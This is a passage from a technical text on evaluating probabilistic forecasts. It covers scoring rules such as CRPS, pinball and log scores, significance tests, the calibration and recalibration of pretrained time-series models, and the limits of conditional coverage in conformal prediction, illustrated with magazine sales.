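The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two limits, so the best limits for a 90% interval are the 5% and 95% quantiles. In the example, these losses are 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, which add up to 7, so the interval score is 20 × 7 = 140. Publications scale the score differently. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) leaves out the factor 2/α, so the same forecast would score 7 there.

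### Pinball loss and the CRPS

Averaging the pinball losses of several quantile forecasts gives a proper score for those quantiles, but the score does not measure how well the model predicts the rest of the distribution.

With a full predictive distribution *F*, where *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below *x*, the planner can use the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*.

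The indicator **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the event *y* ≤ *x*. A forecaster who reports the distribution they believe minimises the expected Brier score at every *x*, and therefore the expected CRPS.

The CRPS is also twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels τ from 0 to 1. If the τ-quantile *q* lies below the outcome *y*, its loss is τ(*y* − *q*), which is τ for each unit of distance between *q* and *y*. A point *x* below the outcome lies between *q* and *y* for every level up to *F*(*x*), so it contributes the integral of τ from 0 to *F*(*x*), which is ½*F*(*x*)². Similarly, a point above the outcome contributes ½(1 − *F*(*x*))². Doubling these gives the integrand of the CRPS. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that a suitably weighted average of interval scores at many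 levels approaches the CRPS.

The CRPS has the same units as the data. For a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so a planner can compare point forecasts and distributions on one scale.

Simulated paths require another form of the same score:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose three simulated values for a month are 17, 30 and 42, and actual sales are 25. The average distance to the outcome is (8 + 5 + 17)/3 = 10. The three pairs of values are 13, 25 and 12 apart, which averages 16.7, so the estimate is 10 − 8.3 = 1.7.

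Some programs also count each value's zero distance to itself. The average distance between values then drops to 11.1 and the estimate rises to 4.4. With *n* paths, this inflates a perfect forecaster's expected score by a fraction 1/*n*, which is 5% for 20 paths and 0.1% for 1,000. A planner should use the same number of paths for every method or leave out the zero distances. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives an equivalent formula that needs only the sorted values, which avoids computing the distances for all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 paths.

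### The log score and the tails

The log score is −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the forecast density at the outcome, or its probability if the outcome is a count. It depends only on the density or probability forecast for the value that occurred, whereas the CRPS also rewards probability placed near that value.

The scores differ most after extreme outcomes. Suppose monthly sales are normally distributed with mean 500 and standard deviation 80. One forecaster issues that distribution and another uses a standard deviation of 160, so the second has the worse expected score. If sales reach 900 one month, the second forecaster scores better that month. The last column shows how many ordinary months of the second forecaster's losses this gain offsets.

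| Score | What it needs | Months cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average pinball loss, levels 10%, 20%, …, 90% | Nine quantiles | 4 |
| CRPS | A distribution or simulated values | 6 |
| Interval score, 90% level | Two limits | 12 |
| Log score | A density, or probabilities of counts | 27 |

This explains why the best inflation factor in the air-pressure study depended on the score. It was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score, because in some cases the five runs nearly agreed and were all wrong. Gneiting and Raftery consider the CRPS an attractive alternative for such data. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* warns that the CRPS can be lenient towards extreme errors, which matters if the planner is worried about those errors.

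The log score becomes infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to even one outcome that occurs. The organisers of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge, capped the penalty at 10, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that the capped score is no longer proper. The log score also requires a density, which simulated paths don't supply, so the planner has to fit or smooth one, and that choice affects the result. When sales are whole numbers, a forecaster who issues a continuous density can improve the score without limit by putting tall, narrow spikes on those numbers. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting contest in 2005. Scoring the probability of each count instead of a density prevents it.

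None of these scores can verify a forecast's far tail. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a result that, for any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail and an expected score arbitrarily close to the first's. A good average score is therefore little evidence that a 99.9% quantile is accurate.

### Averaging across series

Forecast errors measured in copies are larger for magazines with larger circulations. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows that the CRPS penalty for a given relative mistake grows in proportion to the standard deviation, whereas the log-score penalty stays the same. The choice between the two scores can therefore decide how forecasters rank.

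Suppose a publisher has five small magazines with a standard deviation of 20 copies and one large one with a standard deviation of 200. Forecaster A is perfect except that it forecasts twice the true standard deviation for the large magazine. Forecaster B gets the large magazine right but forecasts twice the true standard deviation for each of the five small ones.

| Average over six magazines | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
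|---|---|---|
| CRPS in copies | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| CRPS divided by each magazine's standard deviation | 0.58 | 0.64 |

B has the lower average loss when losses are measured in copies, and A has the lower average loss after scaling. If a wasted copy costs the same for every magazine, the unscaled average is the right one because it reflects the publisher's costs. If each magazine has its own editor who needs a good forecast, scaling is fairer. The M5 organisers partly combined the two approaches by scaling the losses and then weighting each series by its sales in dollars.

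A planner can divide each series' score by its average monthly change in training, the same divisor that puts pooled backtest errors on a common scale. The divisor must not depend on the forecast, or the forecaster could lower the score by inflating the divisor. A series that barely moved in training has a tiny divisor and can dominate the average score, so it helps to check which series contribute most.

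Dividing the total score by that of a simple reference method gives a skill score. Skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonesty becomes negligible with many independent forecasts. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that stays proper:

E|*X* − *y*| / E|*X* − *X*′| + ½ log E|*X* − *X*′|.

Its divisor does depend on the forecast, but the second term charges the forecaster for inflating it.

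Another option is to rank the methods within each series and compare average ranks, as in Sabashvili's benchmark on monthly sales. Ranking removes the effect of each series' scale, but it also ignores how much the methods differ, so a method that is slightly better on most series and far worse on a few can come first.

The same issue arises within one series. Errors are usually larger in December and at the twelve-month horizon, so these count for more in an unscaled average. Reporting scores separately for each horizon shows how the errors differ between horizons.

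### Testing a difference in scores

One forecaster may have a lower average score than another by chance. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for this in 1995. It uses the differences between the two forecasters' scores, so it applies to any of the scores above.

1. At each of *n* origins, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's for the same outcome.
2. Calculate the average difference *d*.
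3. Estimate the variance *γ*₀ of the differences and their covariances *γ*₁, *γ*₂, … at one origin apart, two origins apart, and so on.
4. For forecasts *h* steps ahead, divide *d* by √[(*γ*₀ + 2*γ*₁ + … + 2*γ*ₕ₋₁)/*n*].
5. In a large sample, reject equal expected scores at the 5% level if the result is beyond ±1.96.

The covariances stop at lag *h* − 1 because the errors of good *h*-step forecasts made *h* or more steps apart share no shocks. If the differences remain correlated beyond that lag, the planner should include more covariances.

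Suppose a planner compares two sets of three-month-ahead forecasts from 60 monthly origins. The average difference in CRPS is 2.5 copies, with a standard deviation of 8. Treating the differences as independent gives a standard error of 1.03 and a test statistic of 2.4, which looks significant. But if differences one month apart have a correlation of 0.6 and those two months apart 0.3, the variance of the average is 2.8 times as large. The standard error is then 1.73 and the test statistic 1.4, so the difference is not significant.

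Twelve-month forecasts are much harder to compare because the planner must estimate eleven covariances from 49 numbers, one per origin, and the estimated variance can be negative. With many magazines, it helps to first average the differences across magazines at each origin, as with hits and misses.

A cruder approach is to compare average scores over long blocks of time. Gneiting and colleagues scored 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm. A model that used readings from nearby sites had an average CRPS of 0.97 metres per second, compared with 1.12 for a standard autoregression, and its average was lower in each of the seven months. If the two were equally good and months were independent, the probability of this would be 1/128. The autoregression beat a simpler method in six of the seven months, which is weaker evidence because the probability of winning at least six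 under the same assumptions is 8/128, or about 6%.

### Good scores with bad calibration

Under a proper score, the true distribution does best in the long run, but it is rarely among the candidate forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and the top-ranked forecaster can be badly calibrated.

The earlier simulation of an ideal and a climatological forecaster needs only one more participant to show this. An overconfident forecaster sees the current state but issues a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of the correct 1. The expected scores are:

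| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | CRPS | Interval score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90% | 0.56 | 4.13 | 1.42 |
| Overconfident | 68% | 0.59 | 5.39 | 1.80 |
| Climatological | 90% | 0.80 | 5.83 | 1.77 |

The overconfident forecaster beats the calibrated climatological one by 26% on the CRPS, even though its intervals miss more than three times as often as they should. The climatological forecaster does better only on the log score.

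Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition that explains the result. The expected score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of the historical distribution, here 0.80. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that score if they were perfectly recalibrated. The overconfident forecaster has discrimination of 0.23 and miscalibration of only 0.03. The climatological forecaster has zero for both.

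Real data can show a milder version. In the air-pressure study, the 90% intervals reached their nominal coverage at an inflation factor of 2.11, but the interval score was best at 1.72, where the intervals were 18% narrower and covered less than 90% of outcomes. The same factor applied to every day, so raising it enough to fix the worst days would have widened the intervals on all the others. In Heidrich and colleagues' electricity benchmark, the method with the best average rank on the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, was only mediocre on pinball loss at the 5% and 95% levels, the limits of a 90% interval.

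Planners should use the average score to choose a model that they can still recalibrate. Multiplying the overconfident forecaster's standard deviation by 1/0.6 produces the ideal forecast, but no recalibration can add the information about the current state that the climatological forecaster lacks. The fairest way to compare candidates is to recalibrate them all on one period and score them on a later one.

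The best way to compare forecasts for a stocking decision is by their pinball loss at the quantile level that the costs imply. At the magazine planner's 93% level, the overconfident forecasts would cost 12% less than the climatological ones, even without correction. If the planner needed the 99% quantile, the overconfident forecasts would cost 35% more.

Coverage should come first when someone relies on the stated probability, as in a contract that promises 90% or a limit set by a regulator. An interval labeled 90% that covers only 68% of outcomes is unacceptable in those cases, however good its CRPS. Small gaps in coverage deserve less weight. In the wind study, the winning model's 90% intervals covered 88.4% of outcomes and the autoregression's covered 90.4%, but Gneiting and colleagues judged the winner better calibrated because the autoregression's PIT histogram had a hump. The winner's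 intervals were also 19% narrower.

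## Checking and recalibrating pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster is a large neural network that its developers train once, on many series from many fields. Many papers call it a time series foundation model. A planner gives it a new series' past values, called the context, and gets a forecast without further training.

Most pretrained forecasters return probabilities along with a point forecast, so the planner need not build intervals from past errors. The planner still has to check those probabilities, because the developers never tested them on this magazine's data. A backtest is easy to run because the planner does not have to refit the model at each origin.

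The main danger in backtesting a pretrained forecaster is that it may have seen the outcomes during training. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters. Only about 6% of those datasets were absent from every model's training data. A publisher's private sales records don't have this problem, but a backtest on public data should use only outcomes dated after the model's training data end.

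### Four kinds of output

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the models by the form in which they express uncertainty.

| Output for each future date | How the planner gets a quantile | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a distribution | From a formula or by sampling | Toto 1.0 (a mixture of Student's *t* distributions) |
| Probabilities of value bins | By adding up probabilities from the lowest bin | TabPFN-TS |
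| Quantiles at fixed levels | Directly | TimesFM-3 |
| Sampled paths | From the sorted simulated values | Sundial |

Suppose a model with bins gives next month's sales a 10% probability of falling between 400 and 450 copies, 35% for 450 to 500, 40% for 500 to 550, 12% for 550 to 600 and 3% for 600 to 650. The first three bins add up to 85%. The 93% quantile is therefore two-thirds of the way through the fourth bin, at about 583 copies. The planner can find any other quantile the same way.

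Quantiles have become the most common output. Moirai, for example, returned a mixture of distributions in its first version and switched to quantiles in version 2.0. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that separate quantiles for each date do not determine how the dates depend on each other. Sundial's sampled paths include that dependence, although it may be wrong.

### TabPFN-TS

TabPFN-TS is both a pretrained forecaster and a reduction-based learner. It forecasts through TabPFN, a network that its developers trained on millions of synthetic tables to estimate one column from the others. Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, turn a series into such a table:

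1. Each date becomes a row with a running index, the year, and sines and cosines for calendar cycles such as the day of the week and the month of the year.
2. A Fourier transform finds the strongest cycles in the past values, and each of these adds another sine and cosine.
3. Anything known in advance, such as holidays, can be a further column.
4. The network receives the past rows with their sales and the future rows without them. In one pass, it returns bin probabilities for every future date.

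TabPFN-TS uses no lag columns in its table, because lags would require the model to take its own forecasts as inputs. It therefore avoids the problems of recursive forecasting.

However, TabPFN can't extrapolate a trend. Its training split each synthetic table at random into known and unknown rows, so the unknown values nearly always lay within the range of the known ones. Its forecasts also stay within or close to the range of past sales, much like a decision tree's. If the magazine sells more copies every year, too many outcomes will fall above the upper limit.

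*TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a newer version tuned on synthetic time series. This version ranked second among pretrained forecasters on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. Its quantile loss was 43% below that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Chronos-2, a model trained directly on time series, had a loss 47% below the seasonal naive forecast's and a reported running time of 0.8 seconds, compared with 235 seconds for the TabPFN version.

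*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of TabPFN-TS with Chronos-2 on two German heating networks. Over a full year, both models gave more accurate point forecasts than every model trained on the networks' own data, including direct and recursive boosted trees. Chronos-2 had a slightly better CRPS than TabPFN-TS on both networks.

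### What a fixed set of quantiles rules out

Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. Among the released pretrained models compared in *t0* (2026), it had the best CRPS on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. But it returns only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10, so the widest interval it can supply is 80%, as Ebrahim and colleagues note. It can't supply a 95% interval, which needs the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, or the magazine planner's 93% quantile.

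The planner could extrapolate by assuming a shape for the tail. Suppose the median is 500 copies and the 90% quantile is 600. A normal distribution through those two points puts the 93% quantile at 615 copies, and Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom puts it at 622. That difference is small, but at the 99% quantile the two give 682 and 777, and the model's output provides no basis for choosing between them. *Foundation Model Forecasts* calls extrapolation to such levels unreliable unless the developers retrain the model. Software that returns the outermost quantile instead of extrapolating would give the planner an 80% interval labelled 95%.

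Some models avoid the restriction. Chronos-2 can return quantiles from 1% to 99%, and *Aurora-X* (2026) describes a model that accepts any level the user requests. The planner can also keep TimesFM-3 and add a conformal correction. Conformalized quantile regression works with any starting interval, so with at least 19 past forecasts at the same horizon, it can widen an 80% interval to reach 95% coverage. An upper limit at the magazine's 93% level needs at least 14.

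### Comparison with ARIMA and N-BEATS

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five pretrained forecasters that return quantiles: Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They compared these with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network they trained separately on each dataset. All the models forecast 64 steps ahead.

Adler and colleagues pooled all horizons and, for each of the nine levels from 10% to 90%, measured how far the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile was from the stated level. The table shows the average of the nine distances in percentage points. Pure noise is an artificial series of independent normal values they included as a control.

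| Dataset | Pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Walmart sales, daily | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| New York crime reports, daily | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| US patents, monthly | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
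| Pure noise | 0.4 to 1.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 |

The pretrained models were better calibrated than both baselines in almost every case. They were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, except on the patent data, where every method was overconfident. That was the only monthly dataset, but its 64-month horizon is much longer than most planners need.

The ARIMA results look suspicious. ARIMA should be almost perfect on pure noise, since the right forecast is a constant with a fixed spread. But its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, so a nominal 80% interval would have contained about 99% of outcomes. Other tests have found ARIMA's intervals to be about right or slightly too narrow. Something in the set-up probably made ARIMA perform worse than it should have, so the comparison with it is weak evidence, though the pretrained models' own errors don't depend on the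 baseline.

Adler and colleagues also attached different outputs to the same pretrained networks. Quantiles, Student's *t* distribution and a mixture of distributions were about equally well calibrated. A single normal distribution was worse, with intervals that were too wide.

### Long forecasts in blocks

Many pretrained models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. Chronos-Bolt, for example, returns 64. To go further, the software adds the forecast to the context and runs the model again, which is the recursive strategy with blocks instead of single steps. Adler and colleagues describe three versions:

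- **Median.** The software adds only the mean or median forecast to the context, which discards the uncertainty from earlier blocks.
- **Branching.** The software makes nine copies of the context and extends each with a different quantile. Each copy produces nine quantiles for the next block, and the software reduces the resulting 81 values per step to nine again.
- **Sampled paths.** The software draws random values from the forecast, adds them to the context and continues, as in a bootstrap simulation. Adler and colleagues used 100 paths.

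In forecasts of 256 steps, every model that fed its forecasts back in as input was overconfident, and shorter blocks made this worse. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, coverage was often more than 15 percentage points too low. Sampled paths were better calibrated but took more computation.

Adler and colleagues suggest one reason even sampled paths fall short. The model gives separate quantiles for each step, so the software draws the steps within a block independently. The sampled values then jump at random, without the sustained rises and falls of a real series, and the model forecasts the next block from this unrealistic context.

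TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast 256 steps without feeding their own predictions back in as inputs, tended to be better calibrated. Planners rarely have to worry about such feedback when forecasting twelve months ahead, but they do when forecasting a month of hourly values.

### Three calibration errors

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measures calibration in more detail. Suppose a model forecasts the 90% quantile of many magazines' sales for each of the next twelve months. At each horizon, the planner splits the forecasts into a lower and an upper half by predicted quantile. The table shows the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile.

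| | Low predictions | High predictions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | 87% | 99% | 93% |
| Months 7 to 12 | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| All | 84% | 96% | 90% |

The **pooled error** is the distance between the overall share and the stated level. Here it is zero.

The **horizon-wise error** is the average of the distances at each horizon. Each month is off by 3 points in one direction or the other, so the error is 3 points.

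The **quantile-conditioned error** also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile. The four groups are off by 3, 9, 9 and 3 points, so the error is their average, 6 points. With real data in the study, isotonic regression finds the groups by fitting a curve that never falls as the predicted value increases.

For several quantile levels, the planner averages each error over the levels. The three errors always satisfy

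pooled ≤ horizon-wise ≤ quantile-conditioned.

This holds because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values. The horizon-wise error stops opposite errors in different months from cancelling, and the quantile-conditioned error also stops low and high predictions from cancelling within a month.

### Results for 14 models

The study applied these measures to 14 pretrained forecasters on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, using the nine levels from 10% to 90%. A configuration is a dataset at a particular frequency, such as hourly or daily. The table shows average errors in percentage points for seven of the models.

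| Model | Output | Pooled | Horizon-wise | Quantile-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Moirai-Base (version 1.1) | Distribution parameters | 5.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | Sampled paths | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

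Sundial was by far the worst calibrated, and its nominal 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Drawing 500 paths instead of 100 barely changed its errors. Hoo and colleagues had also found it the worst calibrated of six models. The type of output does not explain the ranking, since TabPFN-TS and Chronos-T5 both use bins but their results differ a lot. Sundial was the only model with sampled paths, so its failure is weak evidence about that approach in general.

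The horizon-wise error was larger than the pooled error in 98% of the model–dataset pairs, and 40% larger on average. The 98% is weak evidence of miscalibration, because the pooled error can never be the larger one and random variation between horizons can make it smaller even for a perfect forecaster. The study's significance tests are more informative. The gap between the two errors was larger than chance would explain in 82% of the pairs that the study could test, and the gap between the horizon-wise and quantile-conditioned errors was larger than chance would explain in 65%.

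Pooling can hide large errors. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, for example, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of 0.8 points but a horizon-wise error of 9.8. Coverage depended on the time of day, and at some horizons it was off by as much as 38 points. On hourly air pollution data, the same model had a pooled error of 1.5 points, but when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. The models often showed this pattern, with high forecasts tending to be too high and low forecasts too low.

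Errors also grew with the horizon. On the 21 configurations with tasks of different lengths, the average horizon-wise error rose from 7.3 points for the short tasks, which averaged 49 steps, to 14.4 points for the long tasks, which averaged 737 steps.

The study also checked four models at more extreme quantile levels. Chronos-2's horizon-wise error was 1.0 point at the 1% quantile, compared with 10.2 at the median. But 1.0 point is as large as the stated probability, so a planner should check that quantile before relying on it. Sundial's error at the 1% quantile was 15.4 points.

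### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies report similar errors, although Adler and colleagues conclude that pretrained forecasters are well calibrated and the later study finds widespread miscalibration. Averaged over Adler and colleagues' six real datasets, the pooled error is 5.6 points for TiRex and 5.8 for Chronos-Bolt. The later study reports 5.0 and 5.1 for the same models on entirely different data.

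The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they compared the models with different things. Adler and colleagues used two poorly calibrated baselines and discussed as an exception the patent data, which account for more than half of those averages. The later study had no classical baseline and compared the models with perfect calibration. It also used the two stricter measures, which can only give an equal or larger error. Finally, it included Sundial and Chronos-T5, which Adler and colleagues did not test.

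A planner can reasonably expect a good pretrained model to be roughly calibrated on average, but not at every horizon or for every kind of month. Neither study covers TimesFM-3.

### Recalibration by relabelling the levels

If a model's 90% quantile exceeds only 83% of outcomes, the planner can treat it as an 83% quantile. Isotonic recalibration does this for all levels at once:

1. Collect past forecasts and their outcomes.
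2. For each level, calculate the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile, pooling all horizons.
3. Make sure that the shares rise with the level. Isotonic regression does this by averaging neighbours that are out of order. If each forecast's quantiles are in order, the pooled shares are too, and this step changes nothing.
4. Interpolate between the levels. The result is a monotone map, meaning that a higher level never gets a lower share.
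5. For a new forecast, find the model's level that matches the probability the planner wants, and use that quantile.

Suppose the shares for an overconfident model are:

| Model's level | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes below | 17% | 52% | 74% | 83% |

80% is two-thirds of the way from 74% to 83%, so a true 80% quantile corresponds to the model's 86.7% level. If the model's 80% and 90% quantiles for next month are 560 and 590 copies, the recalibrated 80% quantile is 580 copies.

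Relabelling can't produce values beyond the model's outermost quantiles. If this model returns no quantiles outside 10% to 90%, recalibration relabels those two as 17% and 83%, so the widest available interval has a nominal level of only 66%. A model that returns more extreme quantiles allows wider intervals. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, the 90% intervals of Chronos-2 contained 77% of outcomes. Recalibration replaced their limits with the model's 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles, and coverage rose to 91%.

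The study fitted the map on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the rest, for 42 configurations with at least 50 forecasts each. On average, the pooled error fell by 37%, the horizon-wise error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The pooled error fell most for the models where it had been largest. It fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM-2.5, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. The horizon-wise error improved in only 62% of the pairs, so recalibration is not always worthwhile.

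When the study used a random 20% instead, the pooled error fell by 67%. Testing recalibration on shuffled forecasts therefore overstates how much it will help in practice, where the correction must be fitted to past data and calibration changes over time.

Other ways of fitting the map worked about equally well, except in the tails. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, worked best when the map was fitted on the levels from 10% to 90% and then applied to the 1% and 99% quantiles. Isotonic recalibration made those two quantiles worse.

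### Why one map cannot repair every horizon

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* also proves that some single map of this kind reduces the pooled error to zero if pooled coverage changes continuously with the level. It also proves that no such map can reduce the horizon-wise error below half the original gap between the horizon-wise and pooled errors.

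The earlier example shows why. The 90% quantile exceeds 93% of outcomes in months 1 to 6 and 87% in months 7 to 12, so the gap is 3 points. A map replaces the 90% quantile with the model's quantile at another level, which is the same for every month. If the new level is higher, each month's quantile rises or stays the same, so months 1 to 6 remain at least 3 points too high. If it is lower, months 7 to 12 remain at least 3 points too low. Either way, half of the months are off by at least 3 points, so the average gap is at least 1.5 points.

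Even that limit is optimistic, because reaching it would require perfecting the other six months without making the first six worse. For Moirai-Small on the hourly traffic data, recalibration raised the horizon-wise error on later forecasts from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

The theorem's last part shows that, in some constructed cases, every map that removes the pooled error raises the quantile-conditioned error by almost 50 points. In these cases, the model covers too much in one situation and too little in another but predicts the same median in both, so the quantile-conditioned error does not separate the two situations. Relabelling makes the predicted medians differ, which reveals the miscoverage.

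The obvious remedy is to fit a separate map for each horizon, but this needs more data. With 60 past origins and twelve horizons, each map is fitted to 60 outcomes instead of 720. Even if those outcomes are independent, the measured share at the 80% level has a standard error of about 5 points, which is not much smaller than the errors the planner wants to correct. A reasonable compromise is to fit one map to each of two or three groups of neighbouring horizons. For hourly data, it may be better to group by time of day, since time of day was what mattered for the traffic speeds.

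Separate maps still apply the same correction to high and low forecasts, and to calm and turbulent periods. Accounting for those differences requires a method that responds to current conditions. For example, *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) applies conformal corrections for changing volatility to Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM.

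## When coverage is right on average but wrong in particular conditions

Suppose daily demand for a magazine has a standard deviation of 5 copies on calm days and 20 on volatile days, and each kind makes up half of all days. Suppose also that the forecasts are right on average and their errors are normally distributed. An interval that extends 25.6 copies either side of every forecast covers 90% of outcomes overall, but it covers practically all of them on calm days and only 80% on volatile ones. To cover 90% on each kind of day, the interval should extend 8.2 copies either side of the forecast on calm days and 32.9 on volatile ones.

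Coverage on volatile days can be much worse if those days are rare. If they make up one day in ten, a half-width of 10.1 copies gives 90% coverage overall, but 96% on calm days and 39% on volatile ones. Recalibrating the pooled intervals won't help in either case, because their overall coverage is already right.

### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

Ideally, a 90% interval would have 90% coverage whatever the features known at the forecast origin, such as temperature or recent sales. If *X* stands for those features, *Y* for the outcome and *C*(*X*) for the interval, the planner wants

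P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α for almost every *x*.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no useful method can guarantee correct coverage at every value of *x* for every possible distribution. A method with that guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every *x*, even on easy data. The only exceptions are values of *x* that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

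Suppose a planner has 100 past days of data, none at exactly 21.37 degrees, and wants an interval for a day at that temperature. Now imagine a second world that differs from the planner's only in a narrow band around 21.37 degrees, which contains one day in 100,000. Inside the band, every level of demand from 0 to 1,000,000 copies is equally likely. With probability 99.9%, none of the planner's 100 days falls in the band, so the data look the same in both worlds and the method gives the same interval. But the guarantee has to hold in the second world too, so the interval must average about 900,000 copies in length. The band could be narrower and the range wider, so no finite length is enough.

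*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference about a conditional mean or median.

The distribution of demand usually changes smoothly with temperature. A planner who assumes this can approach conditional coverage (the stated coverage at each temperature) as data accumulate, but that guarantee depends on the assumption being true.

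### Coverage within groups

A more modest goal is 90% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of all cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that simply issuing 99% intervals achieves this. If only 1% of all outcomes fall outside their intervals, a group with a tenth of the cases can't have a miss rate above 10%, even if it contains every miss. With normal errors of constant size, these intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better.

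The planner therefore has to choose the groups. Vovk's method sorts the calibration errors into categories and sets each new interval's width using the errors in its category. If the errors are exchangeable, coverage is at least 90% in every category. The planner can also set different coverage levels for different categories, such as 95% in December and 80% in other months.

Calibrating a 90% interval separately for each category requires at least nine errors per category, and a small category gives unreliable widths. Ten years of monthly backtests give ten December errors, so the 90% interval for December has to extend to the largest one. Its true coverage has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a category with 50 errors. The planner must also know the category at the forecast origin, which rules out groups such as "days that turned out to be volatile".

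When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a width for every sufficiently large group and use the widest one that applies. This works only if the collection of groups is simple enough, meaning that it has a low VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that the groups can divide in every possible way). The intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is well below δ*n*/(log *n*)², where *n* is the number of calibration errors and δ is the smallest group's share of cases.

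If a group can be any set of months whose last twelve values lie within some distance of a given pattern, the VC dimension is 13. With δ = 10%, δ*n*/(log *n*)² reaches 13 only when *n* is about 11,000 errors, so a few named groups are more realistic for most planners.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more general goal. The planner chooses some functions of the features, scores each hit as 1 and each miss as 0, and subtracts the nominal level from each score. The result, multiplied by any of the chosen functions, must average zero. A function that is 1 in December and 0 otherwise gives nominal coverage in December. The planner could also use temperature as a function, so that misses do not become more common as it gets warmer.

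### Dividing errors by a predicted scale

Instead of sorting errors into groups, a planner can predict their typical size with a second model, as ProbRes does for simulated paths. The conformal version takes the usual quantile of the scaled calibration errors and multiplies it by the predicted size for the new date. (Conformalized quantile regression gets its varying widths from quantile models instead.)

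The table applies this to the original example, with equal numbers of calm and volatile days. In the middle row, the scale model correctly predicts more variation on volatile days but understates the difference, giving standard deviations of 8 copies for calm days and 16 for volatile days.

| Predicted scale (calm, volatile) | Half-widths | Coverage on calm days | Coverage on volatile days | Interval score |
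|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6, 25.6 | 100% | 80% | 70.2 |
| 8, 16 | 13.1, 26.1 | 99% | 81% | 57.3 |
| 5, 20 | 8.2, 32.9 | 90% | 90% | 51.6 |

The imperfect scale model achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement in the interval score, but almost all of it comes from narrower intervals on calm days. Coverage hardly changes on volatile days, when the planner most needs protection. Flexible learners tend to make this kind of error because averaging over similar rows pulls their predictions towards the middle.

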